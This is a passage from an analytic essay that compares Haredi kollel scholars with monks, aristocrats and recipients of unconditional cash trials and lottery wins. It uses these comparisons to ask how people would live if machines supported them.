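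In England, the Act of 1536 closed religious houses with an income below £200 a year, citing the "vicious, carnal, and abominable living" of small communities. The larger houses surrendered over the next four years. Henry VIII needed money, and the Crown sold much of the land within a decade, largely to pay for war. Most monks received pensions, but friars generally got nothing.

Resistance was far greater than in China. In October 1536 a rising began in Lincolnshire and spread across the north, where at least 30,000 people joined what they called the Pilgrimage of Grace. They wanted the abbeys restored and made other demands about taxes, heresy and the king's advisers. Their leader, the lawyer Robert Aske, praised the abbeys for feeding the poor and sheltering travellers. The king promised to consider their complaints, and the rebels went home. After new outbreaks early in 1537, he had about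 200 people executed, including Aske.

Korea's academies were closest to the kollel because they existed for study. Commoners, unlike gentry, had to pay a cloth tax in place of army service, and the academies helped commoners avoid it by enrolling them as students or attendants. The Daewongun, regent for his young son King Gojong, also accused the academies of extorting money from peasants and encouraging factions at court. He closed nearly all of them in 1871 and, in the same period, extended the cloth tax to gentry households.

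Scholars travelled to Seoul to protest outside the palace, and the regent had them driven away. He reportedly said he would not forgive even Confucius if Confucius harmed the people. In 1873 the scholar Choe Ik-hyeon attacked his policies in a petition to the king, and the regent lost power later that year. All but a few of the academies stayed closed.

These closures show that ending support can be dangerous, but they are poor evidence that providing it was dangerous. All three institutions had lasted for centuries, and each ruler was short of money, which is reason enough to seize land whether or not monks cause trouble. Looking only at states that closed monasteries also leaves out countries such as Thailand, where kings supported monks and the arrangement lasted.

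Chinese monks and Korean academy members escaped burdens that fell on their neighbours, so rulers could present closing the monasteries and academies as relief for ordinary taxpayers. English monks, by contrast, had fewer such privileges by the 1530s and gave alms and lodging, and ordinary people took up arms to defend them.

### Idleness or unequal duties

Haredi scholars have full days, and their large protests have been about the draft rather than caused by boredom. Not having jobs may still make it easier for them to protest once they have a cause. A rabbi can bring thousands of students into the street on a weekday, as Tibetan abbots could call out their monks.

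The evidence suggests that unequal duties are the main source of instability and that special payments to one group make it worse. In Israel, the payments give Haredim a reason to vote as a bloc, the bloc can protect their exemption from the draft, and the exemption turns other voters against any government that grants it. Full-time study elsewhere has no such effect, because Haredim in London and Lakewood face no draft and no national government depends on their votes.

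State support has also helped draw Haredi Jews into Israeli politics. Many Haredi rabbis opposed the founding of a secular Jewish state, but their followers now vote in its elections, sit in its parliament and bargain over its budget. The smaller Haredi groups that refuse its money, and often don't vote, are among the most hostile to it.

If machines supported everyone, the grievance about money would lose most of its force, and a party would gain little by demanding stipends for its own voters. The grievance about risk would remain as long as the country needed people to fight. A society that supported everyone equally could still divide bitterly over any dangerous or unpleasant duty that some members did not share.

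## What did aristocrats do with lives free of paid work?

Monks and kollel scholars live on other people's work so that they can pray or study. European aristocrats also lived on other people's work, mostly through rents from land, but they had no common religious task to fill their days. Writers have long treated them as an example of what people do when they don't need a wage.

Clara Collier's essay *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* (Asterisk, 2026) draws a gloomy conclusion from aristocrats' lives. It responds to economists such as Alex Imas, who expects that once machines can do most work, the remaining jobs will depend on personal relationships. Collier fears that he is right. She thinks people can live meaningful lives without work, but they still need the respect of their peers, which a job lets them earn by what they do. Without jobs, she thinks, respect would depend on their family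 or group, and people would spend their time protecting the group's rank, enforcing its rules and keeping outsiders away.

### Rank at court

Collier begins with the duc de Saint-Simon, a nobleman at Versailles under Louis XIV who left famous memoirs. He spent much of his life on disputes over ceremony, such as which families could use a heraldic emblem and whether magistrates could wear a ceremonial hat in front of dukes. He resented the king for raising his illegitimate children in rank and for letting talented commoners run the government. Courtiers went to the theatre to see who else had come and studied one another's clothes for signs of loyalty to a faction.

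Saint-Simon was unusually petty, so Collier also uses the memoirs of Catherine the Great, who read widely and went on to rule Russia. She describes courtiers in St Petersburg who were just as absorbed in who had spoken to whom and who might have offended the empress. The historian Antoine Lilti read what the hosts and guests of the Paris salons wrote and found that they mostly exchanged political gossip, even though the salons are famous for philosophy.

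These courtiers had no jobs, but they depended on the monarch for land and lucrative positions. A noble who misjudged a shift in royal favour could lose income as well as face, so gossip was partly how he made his living. Collier also accepts the sociologist Norbert Elias's point that centuries of feudal ceremony had shaped these people, and she thinks a modern society would start from a saner place. Versailles housed only a small fraction of the French nobility, which had about 250,000 members in 1789 according to *The Evolution of the British Aristocracy in the Twentieth Century*. The court is better evidence about a future in which a few people control the machines and hand out what the machines produce, because everyone else would again need a patron.

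### Charity boards in the Midwest

Ostrander (1984), in *Women of the Upper Class*, interviewed rich women in one Midwestern city, and Collier considers them the best modern case. None of them grew up expecting to work for pay, and only one did. They entertained, supported their husbands and steered their children towards suitable marriages, but this left much of the week free. They spent it serving on the boards of hospitals, charities, the opera and the symphony, where they mostly raised money from other rich people. Most enjoyed this, partly because it gave them more responsibility than they could have had in a paid profession. About a third disliked it but did it anyway.

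The women struggled to name anything their volunteering had achieved. "It's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying," one of them told Ostrander. Collier is disturbed that people who could have done almost anything settled on one obligatory activity whose value they doubted. She also notes that many of the women did not want the charities' paid staff, or the people the charities served, to have much influence, and the boards kept the same families in charge.

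But these women had limited freedom despite their money. Ostrander concluded that they were subservient to their husbands and to the duty of raising children. Their free time depended on a husband's income, and a wife who refused to volunteer would probably have harmed her family's position. Their lives are therefore weak evidence about people who have a secure income of their own. Collier describes them as much nicer than the courtiers of Versailles, and their lives as pleasant but small.

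### Working people who cared little about work

Collier's third case looks out of place because the people in it had jobs. The sociologist Herbert Gans lived among second-generation Italian Americans in Boston's West End in 1957 and 1958. Most of the men did unskilled or semi-skilled work and neither expected nor wanted a career. They spent their evenings in one another's apartments, mostly gossiping with siblings, cousins, in-laws and a few childhood friends. A man's standing depended on his loyalty to this group and his talent as a talker. Boys bullied a classmate who did too well at school. A family that had moved to a better-off town told Gans, "People don't visit us here; they think we're rich."

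The West Enders had jobs, yet they were as exclusive as the courtiers and the charity women and watched one another as closely, so Collier argues that a lack of jobs cannot explain this behavior. None of the three groups got status from work. Collier concludes that people become clannish when they depend on the group for respect, whether or not they are idle.

Gans explained the same behaviour differently. He thought that poor people with exploitative bosses and corrupt politicians had good reason to trust only their relatives, and he saw this attitude fade as their prospects improved. The most ambitious residents had also moved away already. Limited opportunity may therefore be a better explanation of West Enders' behaviour than the source of their respect.

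Collier also offers evidence that jobs provide something better. About 85 percent of Americans say they are satisfied with their jobs. The anthropologist Claudia Strauss found that most of the workers she studied were relieved to return to work after the Covid lockdowns, and that above all they liked feeling competent and respected. In the late 1930s the US government paid writers to record the life stories of thousands of elderly Americans, and work featured in them as prominently as family and community. But these people all lived in a country that honours work, so their answers do not rule out other ways of earning respect.

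Collier does not discuss Haredi men, but they are a useful test of her argument. A Haredi scholar earns respect for a skill, as a good carpenter does, yet his community polices its members at least as strictly as the West End did. Respect for achievement is evidently not enough to make a group tolerant. Modern workers may be freer mainly because they can fail in one trade, or quarrel with one set of colleagues, and still earn respect elsewhere.

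### Veblen and Keynes on the rich

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the American economist Thorstein Veblen explained the habits of the rich as a form of display. He defined leisure as time spent unproductively, which is not the same as doing nothing. He argued that people honour wealth only when they can see evidence of it, and that the most convenient evidence is not working. The leisure class therefore occupied itself with government, war, sport and religious observance. Veblen thought that manners, dead languages, correct spelling and a knowledge of race-horses were proof of leisure spent out of sight, because nobody could acquire them without years of spare time. In the end, he argued, people come to find work shameful in itself, and some who have lost their money are "morally unable to stoop to gainful pursuits."

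Long Talmud study resembles the accomplishments Veblen listed, but it signals commitment rather than wealth. Both signals work because people could have spent the time earning money. If nobody could earn a wage, idleness would no longer show that someone was rich. Difficult accomplishments could still set people apart, but as evidence of talent or persistence.

Veblen's theory is hard to test because he could describe almost any unpaid activity as a display of leisure. He included scholarship without asking how much of it people do out of curiosity.

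In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes treated the rich as an early trial of everyone's future. He predicted that within a century people in the most advanced countries would be four to eight times better off, and that their lasting problem would be how to use their freedom. He called the wealthy "our advance guard" and thought that most of them had "failed disastrously." He also saw something like a nervous breakdown among well-to-do wives, who no longer had to cook and mend but had found nothing more amusing to do.

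Keynes limited this verdict to people with "an independent income but no associations or duties or ties." He also thought leisure would be hardest for ordinary people who no longer had roots in a traditional society. A kollel scholar has duties, ties and tradition, so his contentment doesn't contradict Keynes's fears for people who lack them. Secular people who lost their jobs to machines would be closer to the rich people Keynes described. He expected people to do better with practice, and suggested that a three-hour working day would satisfy most people's need for tasks. He gave no figures, only his impression of how rich people behaved.

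Keynes was closer to Collier on rivalry. He distinguished needs people have regardless of what their neighbours own from needs they satisfy only by feeling superior. He expected growth to meet the first kind but thought the second might be insatiable.

### Peers who governed and peers who experimented

Most British aristocrats before the late nineteenth century had duties, unlike Keynes's idle rich. According to The New York Review of Books, peers sat in the House of Lords, in effect nominated hundreds of members of the House of Commons, and found posts for their younger sons in the army, the navy, the Church and the public service. About 750 landed families owned estates of 10,000 to 30,000 acres, and the greatest peers owned more. Someone had to oversee tenants, repairs and rents, even if the owner hired a steward for the daily work. Normally only the eldest son inherited a title, and his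 younger brothers often had to earn a living.

Allen (2009) argues that the aristocrats who ruled England from about 1550 to 1880 were valuable as trustworthy servants of the Crown, and that their extravagance helped make them trustworthy. The Crown could not easily check whether a distant official was honest. An aristocrat's great house and expensive social position served as a kind of bond, which Allen calls hostage capital, because they would lose much of their value if he disgraced himself. The theory explains spending that otherwise looks wasteful, but aristocrats also made the laws that protected their estates, so they could have kept their wealth without serving anyone well.

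Keynes and George Orwell both criticized the idle rich at least fifty years after the period in which Allen thinks aristocrats governed. Orwell, whom Panickssery quotes in *Aristocracy and Hostage Capital*, described them in 1941 as a "functionless class" who lived on investments. Both writers were looking at rich people who had kept their income after losing their role in government, and that loss may explain much of what they disliked.

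Some aristocrats used their freedom for science. Henry Cavendish, a grandson of two dukes, lived on family money and in 1798 published a measurement of the Earth's density that was within about 1 percent of the modern value. In the 1840s the third Earl of Rosse built the largest telescope in the world at his castle in Ireland and discovered that some nebulae, which astronomers now know to be galaxies, are spirals. Others paid artists, as when three Viennese aristocrats promised Beethoven a yearly income in 1809 if he stayed in the Austrian lands. These men are famous because they were exceptional, and nobody has counted how many peers did nothing similar. But Cavendish and Rosse show that a person with money and curiosity can do serious work without an employer.

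### Marriage and childlessness in the British peerage

The best figures on aristocratic families come from the demographer T. H. Hollingsworth, who in the 1960s compiled the births, marriages and deaths of British and Irish peers and their children. The UK Data Service's *British Peers, 1603-1959* describes the dataset, which now covers about 26,000 people, including peers born as early as 1527. If wealth and free time led people to have many children, these families should have been very large.

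They were often empty instead. Gobbi and Goñi (2019), in *Childless Aristocrats*, used Hollingsworth's records to study how many marriages produced no children.

| Group | Married but childless |
|---|---|
| Daughters of British peers, 1600s | 30–40% |
| General population of England, 1600s | about 10% |
| French aristocracy, 1650–1699 | 9% |
| Aristocracy of Hesse-Kassel, Germany, 1650–1699 | 5% |
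| Heirs to British peerages who married 1650–1882 | 17% |
| Daughters of British peers, by 1850 | about 10% |

The French and German rates come from small samples, but they suggest that leisure alone did not leave British aristocrats childless. The heirs who had children had 5.64 on average. Including the childless, married heirs averaged 0.83 × 5.64 = 4.7 births, fewer than the roughly six that a Haredi woman has in Israel today. Peers began to have smaller families around 1810, about eighty years before the general population.

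Many aristocrats never married. *Marriage Patterns in the Early Modern British Landed Elite* (2026) follows 1,784 sons and 1,568 daughters of Warwickshire's landed families. Among peers' children, every daughter and every eldest son born before 1550 married, but only 58 percent of daughters and 70 percent of sons born between 1700 and 1749 did. These percentages are rough, because the study includes only 469 children of peers over 350 years. In Portugal after 1650, noble families typically married off one son and one daughter in each generation, and about a third of the children entered the Church. Each marriage meant a dowry or another household to support, so the families' motive resembled that of Tibetan families who sent a spare son to a monastery.

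Peers also controlled whom their children met. The children courted during the London Season, a yearly round of balls and parties that introduced young women to aristocratic bachelors. When Queen Victoria's mourning for her husband interrupted the Season from 1861 to 1863, marriages between peers' families and commoners rose by 40 percent. This supports Collier's view that such families worked hard to keep outsiders away, but it also suggests that their exclusiveness weakened quickly without the Season.

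### How inheritance rules produced heirs

Gobbi and Goñi attribute much of the fall in childlessness to a contract called a settlement. From about 1650, a landowner and his heir usually signed one when the heir married. The heir gave up the right to sell the family estate, which would pass intact to his own first son, and his father gave him an income until he inherited. Because the heir could not sell the estate, he could benefit from most of its value only by having a son to inherit it.

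If the father died before the wedding, the heir had nobody to sign a settlement with. The sixth Lord Craven died when his heir was barely eighteen. The young man was free to sell large parts of the estate, and he did not marry until he was 37, when he married an actress.

Records rarely show who signed, so Gobbi and Goñi used whether the father was alive at the wedding as a proxy. That could mislead, since an heir might delay marriage until his father died for reasons that also made him less likely to have children. They therefore relied on chance differences in heirs' birth order. An heir born after several sisters had an older father, who was less likely to be alive at the wedding. A third-born heir was 10 percentage points less likely than a first-born to marry in his father's lifetime.

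By this method, a settlement lowered the chance that a couple had no children by 14.7 percentage points, but had no clear effect on how many children parents had. Gobbi and Goñi found no effect among younger sons, who did not inherit the estate. They also found none in Scotland, where landowners could tie up land forever and did not need a new contract at each wedding. A father's survival could have affected his sons in other ways, so these two checks make the result much more convincing.

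Gobbi and Goñi write, including in the version published in 2021, that settlements reduced childlessness to its natural rate, which they put at 2.4 percent, the figure for the Hutterites, a religious community whose members marry young and rarely limit births. They appear to have subtracted the effect of settlements from the average rate of 17 percent, but that average already includes the 56 percent of heirs who probably signed. If signing lowered the rate by 14.7 points, the rate would have been 17 + 0.56 × 14.7 = 25 percent for heirs who did not sign and about 10.5 percent for those who did. Settlements would then have brought childlessness among peers down to about the level of ordinary couples, which is still a large change.

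Heirs who signed the contract and heirs who did not were equally free from paid work, so leisure cannot explain the difference between them. The contract gave couples a reason to have one son, which made them more likely to have a first child but did not lead to larger families.

### Peers and scholars compared

Kollel scholars share one task, whereas peers each had their own duties and courtiers at Versailles mainly shared a contest for rank. The women Ostrander interviewed shared the task of charity work, but some of them doubted that it did any good. Nobody can measure the good that Talmud study does either, and the scholars differ from these women mainly in believing that their work does good.

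Peers usually got their position by birth, and Saint-Simon was furious when the king promoted people for ability. Most Haredim are also born into their community, but a boy with no gift for study can fail there, while a duke's rank did not depend on ability. In Britain, only one son inherited the title, which also kept the class small enough for its land to support, whereas Lithuanian Haredim want every son to study.

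Aristocrats were expected to spend lavishly. Feasts at Versailles could last a week and employ hundreds of servants dressed as figures from myth. Haredi rules, by contrast, discourage most luxuries, which helps a scholar's family live on a modest income. If machines made goods cheap, a community would need such limits less, but it might keep them as a test of commitment.

Aristocrats and kollel scholars also differ in how much they depend on the approval of the people who support them. A landowner's tenants owed him rent whatever they thought of how he spent his time. A kollel scholar's supporters can stop paying, so he has less security and more reason to use his time in a way that they respect. Rich Americans felt more pressure than these landowners to justify themselves. Alexis de Tocqueville wrote in the nineteenth century that they believed they owed the public some useful activity,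 and the women on the charity boards felt the same need to give something back.

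## What do people do when they are given money without conditions?

Aristocrats inherited a rank along with their income and were raised to know how to use the money, whereas people in trials of unconditional cash receive only the money. Researchers usually pick the recipients at random and compare them with a similar group who get little or nothing, so any later difference between the groups is probably due to the money. According to The 19th (2024), the United States alone has had more than 150 guaranteed income programmes since 2018, with over 50,000 recipients. The four trials in the table are among the best known.

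| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, United States | 1,000 low-income adults aged 21–40 | $1,000 a month | 3 years, 2020–2023 |
| Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen, Germany | 122 adults aged 21–40 who lived alone | €1,200 a month | 3 years from 2021 |
| Finnish government | 2,000 unemployed adults aged 25–58 | €560 a month | 2 years, 2017–2018 |
| GiveDirectly, Kenya | More than 21,000 villagers | About $0.75 a day, or a lump sum | Up to 12 years from 2018 |

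### Slightly shorter hours in Texas and Illinois

OpenResearch, a nonprofit lab founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, ran a trial in the areas around Dallas and Chicago. The 2,000 people in the control group received $50 a month, and the other participants received $1,000. Participants' households had an average income of about $29,900 in 2019, so an extra $1,000 a month would raise that by 40 percent.

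*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and that their partners cut their hours by about as much. Recipients were also 4.1 percentage points less likely to be in the labor market. For each dollar received, a recipient's other income fell by about 16 cents and the household's by about 28 cents.

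Participants used a phone app to record how they spent randomly chosen days. Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure, and Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small changes in the time they gave to childcare, exercise, job hunting or self-improvement. But the one to two hours a week they gained is 9 to 17 minutes a day. People can fill that much time without finding a new occupation, so the result is weak evidence about how they would fill a whole working week.

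The money changed little else about recipients' careers. They were more interested in starting a business but no more likely to start one, and their jobs were no better than the control group's. They did not earn significantly more degrees, although the estimates were larger for younger people. There was no significant net change in marriage or divorce. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) found little change in who made household decisions or did the housework.

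Recipients reported higher wellbeing than the control group in the first year, but not by the second. They may have got used to the money. The first year also fell during the pandemic, when an extra $1,000 a month may have relieved more worry than it did later.

### Lasting gains in Germany

The German trial was much smaller. Its main analysis compared 107 recipients with 1,580 people who did not get the money, according to Sinar Daily's *Universal basic income does not stop people working*. DIW Berlin, an economic research institute, ran the trial with Mein Grundeinkommen, an association that promotes basic income. About 140,000 private donors paid for it, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*.

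The broadcaster DW reported that recipients kept working about 40 hours a week on average. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Income and Labor Supply*, found no effect on employment, and a small shift to part-time work that was not statistically significant. Slightly more recipients enrolled in training or education. DW reported that recipients changed jobs significantly more often, but Bernhard and colleagues found no such effect. Their result is probably more reliable because they used administrative records as well as surveys.

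With only 107 recipients, the German trial could easily have missed a small change in hours. If weekly hours vary between people with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 hours, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 2 × 10 × √(1/107 + 1/1,580) = 2 hours either way. Adjusting for each person's hours before the trial would narrow the margin, but the German result is still compatible with the American fall of one to two hours.

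The gains in wellbeing were large enough to stand out even in a small sample. Jürgen Schupp, the study's lead researcher, reported them in *Debunking the social hammock myth*, an interview on the site of UBIE, a group that campaigns for basic income. Life satisfaction rose by 0.417 standard deviations, mental health by 0.347 and sense of purpose by 0.250. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average recipient was more satisfied with life than about 66 percent of the control group. Recipients also spent about four more hours a week on social activities.

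WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026) reports that about 80 percent of the gains in wellbeing and freedom to make decisions in the German trial were still detectable more than a year after the last payment. In the American trial, the gains disappeared before the payments ended. Savings may explain part of the difference. The Germans saved about 37 percent of their €43,200, so someone who left those savings untouched still had about €16,000 when the payments stopped. The Americans were poorer and spent nearly all of the money each month.

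Recipients in both countries knew they were getting the money, and the other participants knew they were not, so the surveys may exaggerate the gains. But both trials had this problem, so it cannot explain why the gains lasted in only one of them.

### Finland's unemployed

Finland's trial was closer to a reform of unemployment benefits than to an experiment in living without work. The government selected 2,000 people who were receiving the minimum unemployment benefit and required them to take part. According to *Removing welfare traps*, someone who stayed out of work had the same income as before, but no longer had to look for a job to receive it. Someone who found work kept the €560 on top of the wage. The trial therefore gave recipients a stronger financial reason to work than other unemployed people had.

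Finland's basic income experiment had little effect on employment. In the first year, the number of days recipients worked did not change significantly. From November 2017 to October 2018, they worked 78 days on average, six more than the control group, according to Finland Toolbox's *Finland’s Basic Income Experiment 2017–2018*. It is uncertain whether the basic income caused this gain, because in 2018 the government began putting more pressure on unemployed people to find work, which may have affected the two groups differently.

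Recipients said they were more satisfied with their lives and under less mental strain, but Hiilamo and Oberndorfer (2025) put the survey's response rate at only 20 percent. Among recipients the rate was 28 percent (569 people), so it must have been lower in the control group. If satisfied recipients were more likely to answer, the survey overstated the benefit.

Prescription records avoid this problem because they cover everyone. Hämäläinen, Simanainen and Verho (2025), in *Health effects of cash transfers*, found that recipients used 8 to 11 percent less psychotropic medication, which includes antidepressants. Most recipients kept claiming unemployment benefits, which had conditions, so Hämäläinen and colleagues credit the extra income rather than freedom from those conditions. According to *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*, the health gains largely faded once the trial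 ended, and the payments had no substantial effect on births.

The basic income may have had two opposite effects on births that offset each other. *How Changes in Cash Transfers Can Affect Childbearing Among Low-Income Women* (Simanainen, 2025) found that women who received the basic income were less likely to have a child, while women whose spouses received it were more likely to. A woman who could keep the payment on top of a wage had more to gain from working, so she would give up more by having a baby. A payment to her husband raised the couple's income without changing what she could gain from working. This matches the economic reasoning Berman applied to Haredi mothers.

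### Whole villages in Kenya

In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly pays everyone in the villages it selects. In *12-year study looks at effects of universal basic income*, Linke (2018) described plans to give $25 million to more than 21,000 people. Some villages receive monthly payments for 12 years, others received them for two years, and others got a single large sum. The longest payments should continue until about 2030, so the effects of lifelong or nearly lifelong security are still to come.

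Banerjee, Faye and colleagues reported the early results in *Universal Basic Income* (2023). People in the villages with long-term payments did the same total amount of work as before, but moved from wage jobs into their own businesses. These villages gained businesses, mostly outside farming, and business revenues rose. In a phone survey during the first months of the pandemic, recipients reported modestly less hunger, sickness and depression than people in villages without payments.

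Many of these villagers were poor enough that a few hundred dollars paid for a shop's first stock, and neighbours who had also received cash became its customers. People in a rich country who had lost their jobs to automation would have few such opportunities. But the Kenyan trial comes closer to a universal income than the other three because it pays whole communities.

### Irish artists and their extra hours

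Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts is the scheme most like a kollel, because it pays people to follow a vocation. The pilot ran from August 2022 to February 2026. More than 9,000 people applied, and the government chose 2,000 at random from the more than 8,200 it judged eligible. It paid each person chosen €325 a week. It also paid about 1,000 others €650 a year to answer the same surveys as the recipients.

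To qualify for the Basic Income for the Arts scheme, applicants needed two pieces of evidence, such as membership of an artists' body, income from art or work in a curated exhibition (Feldkircher and O'Donnell, 2024, *Basic Income for the Arts Impact Assessment (First year)*). Nobody judged the quality of their art, and recipients had no minimum number of hours.

According to the Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts*, artists who received the money spent almost 8 hours a week more on their creative practice than the control group after one year. After two years, the difference was 11 hours, and recipients spent nearly 24 hours a week making work, compared with 19 in the control group. Creatives Unite's *Ireland* (2025) adds that the control group had been cutting its hours, so part of the gap comes from artists who could no longer afford to spend as much time on their art. Recipients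 also completed about four more works than the control group in the previous six months.

About six hours a week of the recipients' first-year gains in creative practice and leisure have no clear source. Recipients spent almost 8 more hours a week on creative practice and one more on leisure, but only 2.7 fewer on work outside the arts, and Feldkircher and O'Donnell found no change in their housework, caring, sleep, exercise or volunteering. Some of the six hours could have come from cuts in several of these activities that were each too small to detect. Recipients may also have overstated their hours, since they knew the scheme's purpose and had reason to hope that good results would keep it going. The gain in creative time is probably real but smaller than 11 hours.

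Wellbeing improved more in the second year than in the first, the opposite of the American pattern. After two years, 54 percent of recipients had felt depressed or downhearted in the previous four weeks, compared with 75 percent of the control group. Recipients rated their lives about 7 out of 10 and the control group about 6, according to The Journal of Music's *Ireland publishes latest report on Basic Income for the Arts Pilot*. The artists had started from a low point, and even recipients were far more likely to feel depressed than the general population, whose rate was about 32 percent. Nearly 30 percent of recipients still could not afford two or more basic items on a government list, such as heating or a warm coat.

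Interviews with more than 50 recipients suggest that the payment gave them standing as well as money. Social Justice Ireland's *Basic Income for Artists continues to have a positive impact* reports that they felt validated and more confident in their profession and their wider relationships. Recipients were chosen at random, so this recognition must have come from the state's decision that art deserved an income, not from a judgment of their talent. Kollel scholars get similar recognition from their stipends, but their neighbours also agree that their work deserves support.

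A separate programme paid artists in New York State $1,000 a month for 18 months. They did 3.9 more hours of arts work and 2.4 fewer hours of other work a week than comparable artists, according to Common Ground's *We studied what happened when financially struggling artists received $1,000 a month*. Their earnings fell by about $11,600 a year, nearly as much as the payments added. Economists call this a work-preference pattern, in which people who value a kind of work for itself use extra money to do more of it, even at lower pay. The usual theory predicts that they will take more leisure instead.

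Ireland made its scheme permanent in 2026, but each group of 2,000 artists receives the money for only three years before another draw. Applicants now need three proofs of professional practice instead of two. More than 10,000 people applied by the May deadline, and Baker (2026), in *Update on Ireland’s Basic Income for the Arts*, reported on December 4 that the government had selected only 1,247. Another 166 applicants had appealed rulings that they were ineligible, and 150 had lost. The Irish Times' *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (2026) reported the delay and quoted rejected applicants calling the process "prejudicial" and "maddening." The final report on the pilot is still unpublished.

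A kollel also has to decide who counts as a scholar, but it doesn't need a lottery because it can admit any man who meets its standard. His place also doesn't expire after three years.

### What lottery winners do

Few trials pay anyone enough to stop working for good, but lotteries sometimes do. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind review published in September, reports that 85 to 89 percent of winners in American and Swedish studies kept working. The average prize was just under $400,000 in the Swedish study and $7.2 million in one of the American ones. Many Swedish winners used the money to take a few weeks' unpaid leave or shorten their hours.

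The size of the prize still matters. In the American study, winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average, well below the average for all winners. If about 15 percent stopped, they must have won around $18 million on average. Older winners were also more likely to stop, while people who saw work as central to their identity or had rewarding jobs were more likely to keep working. Vivalt and colleagues note that lottery players tend to have higher incomes and take more risks than the people a basic income would mostly help.

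In Sweden's lottery records, the economist David Cesarini and his colleagues also found that men who won large prizes were more likely to marry, were less likely to divorce and had more children. For women, the only clear effect was a higher risk of divorce in the first years after the win. The Finnish births show a similar pattern, with men having more children after receiving money and women not.

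Cesarini and colleagues think that wealth made the men more attractive as partners. If so, part of the effect comes from being richer than other men, and an income that everyone received would not produce that part. Haredi students similarly compete for marriage partners, but through learning instead of money.

### People who already live without jobs

Chan and colleagues reviewed how people fare when they do not work or do not need to. Their review covers lottery winners, unemployed people, retirees, financially dependent spouses and citizens of the Gulf states.

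Unemployment lowers life satisfaction and damages mental health, and the harm goes beyond the loss of income. In a study of Danish plant closures, workers who lost their jobs were 79 percent more likely to die that year and still 11 percent more likely 20 years later. Day-to-day mood suffers less, because people replace tedious work with leisure.

An Australian study of unemployed people tested Jahoda's explanation for this harm against a rival one, that lack of money causes most of it. Financial strain was the strongest predictor of distress. Of Jahoda's five latent benefits, a lack of status, time structure or shared purpose also predicted distress, but a lack of social contact or regular activity did not. The study surveyed people only once, so it cannot prove causes, but it suggests that the kollel's timetable and sense of mission may matter more than the social contact it provides.

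Retirees do much better. More than 90 percent of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. In one study, about 70 percent felt much the same after retiring, and a quarter felt worse at first and then recovered. The study included only people who survived for about eight years, so it may have left out some who fared badly. But retirement speeds the decline of memory and reasoning.

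How well mothers fare depends on whether their situation matches what they want. One study found that mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job were worse off than mothers who worked for the money but would rather have been at home. Depending on a spouse also carries a later risk, since women's standard of living falls by 45 percent on average after a divorce past age 50, compared with 21 percent for men.

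Chan and colleagues explain these differences by three factors:

- **Choice.** People who choose to stop working usually do well. The 20 to 30 percent of retirees who feel that someone or something forced them out do much worse.
- **Substitute activities.** Volunteering and hobbies can replace some of what a job provides. Older adults benefit from as little as one or two hours of volunteering a week.
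- **Social norms and support.** Joblessness hurts more where people think everyone ought to work, and less where benefits are generous.

The best evidence for the third factor comes from people who go straight from unemployment into retirement. In a German study, these people became markedly more satisfied with their lives once nobody expected them to have a job, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23 percent when people passed the age of early retirement.

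The review does not discuss study communities, which would test its first factor, choice. Young Haredi men have little choice about full-time study, yet Haredim report high satisfaction, so a full day's occupation and neighbours who approve of it may partly make up for the lack of choice. But students in the soft yeshivas, who are often there for lack of an alternative, are less satisfied, as one would expect from the review.

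Chan and colleagues conclude that cash alone is "highly insufficient" because it replaces only the pay from a job. They did not use trials of basic income because most recipients still work. The German recipients' sense of purpose rose by a quarter of a standard deviation, so cash can evidently do more than pay bills. But nearly all of them had jobs, so their experience shows what cash adds to work rather than what it can provide in place of work.

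Marienthal, the village where Jahoda studied unemployment in the 1930s, has recently tried an alternative to unconditional payments by guaranteeing jobs to people who have been out of work for a long time. Maximilian Kasy, one of the German trial's researchers, helped to evaluate the job guarantee and found that it improved participants' wellbeing as well as their incomes. EconfIP's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), which Kasy co-wrote, compares how the two policies affect people's autonomy.

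### What a three-year payment cannot show

Recipients in most trials know when the money will stop. A 30-year-old who received $1,000 a month for three years and spread the $36,000 over the 35 years until retirement would have only about $86 more a month, too little to justify leaving a career. The OpenResearch recipients spent the money almost as it arrived, but few people would give up a good job for three years of modest income. The recipients' earnings also fell further behind the control group's as the trial went on, which suggests that a permanent payment would reduce work by more than the trial measured.

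A kollel student can expect support for decades, so he goes without the schooling and early work experience that a cash recipient would be unwise to give up.

Most trials also pay only a few people in each community. An American or German recipient who stopped working would have found most friends busy on a weekday morning, while a scholar's study partner is free at the same hours. This difference could have a large effect, because a British study in Chan and colleagues' review found that unemployment hurts people less when their partner or many others in their region are also out of work. Of the four trials, only the Kenyan one pays whole communities at once, and its villagers are too poor to use the money for leisure.

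The recipients' neighbours still respected people for having jobs. Someone who lived on the payment alone might have had to explain himself to relatives, as early retirees and unemployed people often do. Among Lithuanian Haredim, by contrast, a man has to explain himself if he takes a job early. No trial can change what a whole society honours, so the trials probably overstate how likely people would be to keep working if the norm weakened.

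The cash trials may also overstate how much money improves wellbeing. Susann Fiedler, who co-led the German study, credits much of the improvement to the recipients' sense that they could leave a bad job, which reduced their stress and strengthened their bargaining position with employers. Someone with no employer would not get this benefit. Many kollel men are not free to leave full-time study either, because they lack the schooling for other work or would face the draft.

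Finally, unlike the cash programs, a kollel tells its members how to spend their time. The American recipients gained a little time and spent most of it on leisure. The Irish artists gained more time and spent it on art, which they had already chosen as their work. Few people already have such a vocation, and most of Tibet's monks did not take up study either.

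## What would change if machines paid for the scholars and could also do the studying?

A Haredi scholar studies while his wife, his parents and his fellow citizens support him. Machines might produce enough to support him without anyone else's labor, and AI systems can already find sources, summarise arguments and raise objections, which is much of what he does all day.

### What machine income would remove

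Kollel wives would probably gain the most. Income from machines would let them give up their paid jobs, although they would still have the children to look after. It would also end the poverty of families that now live on one modest wage.

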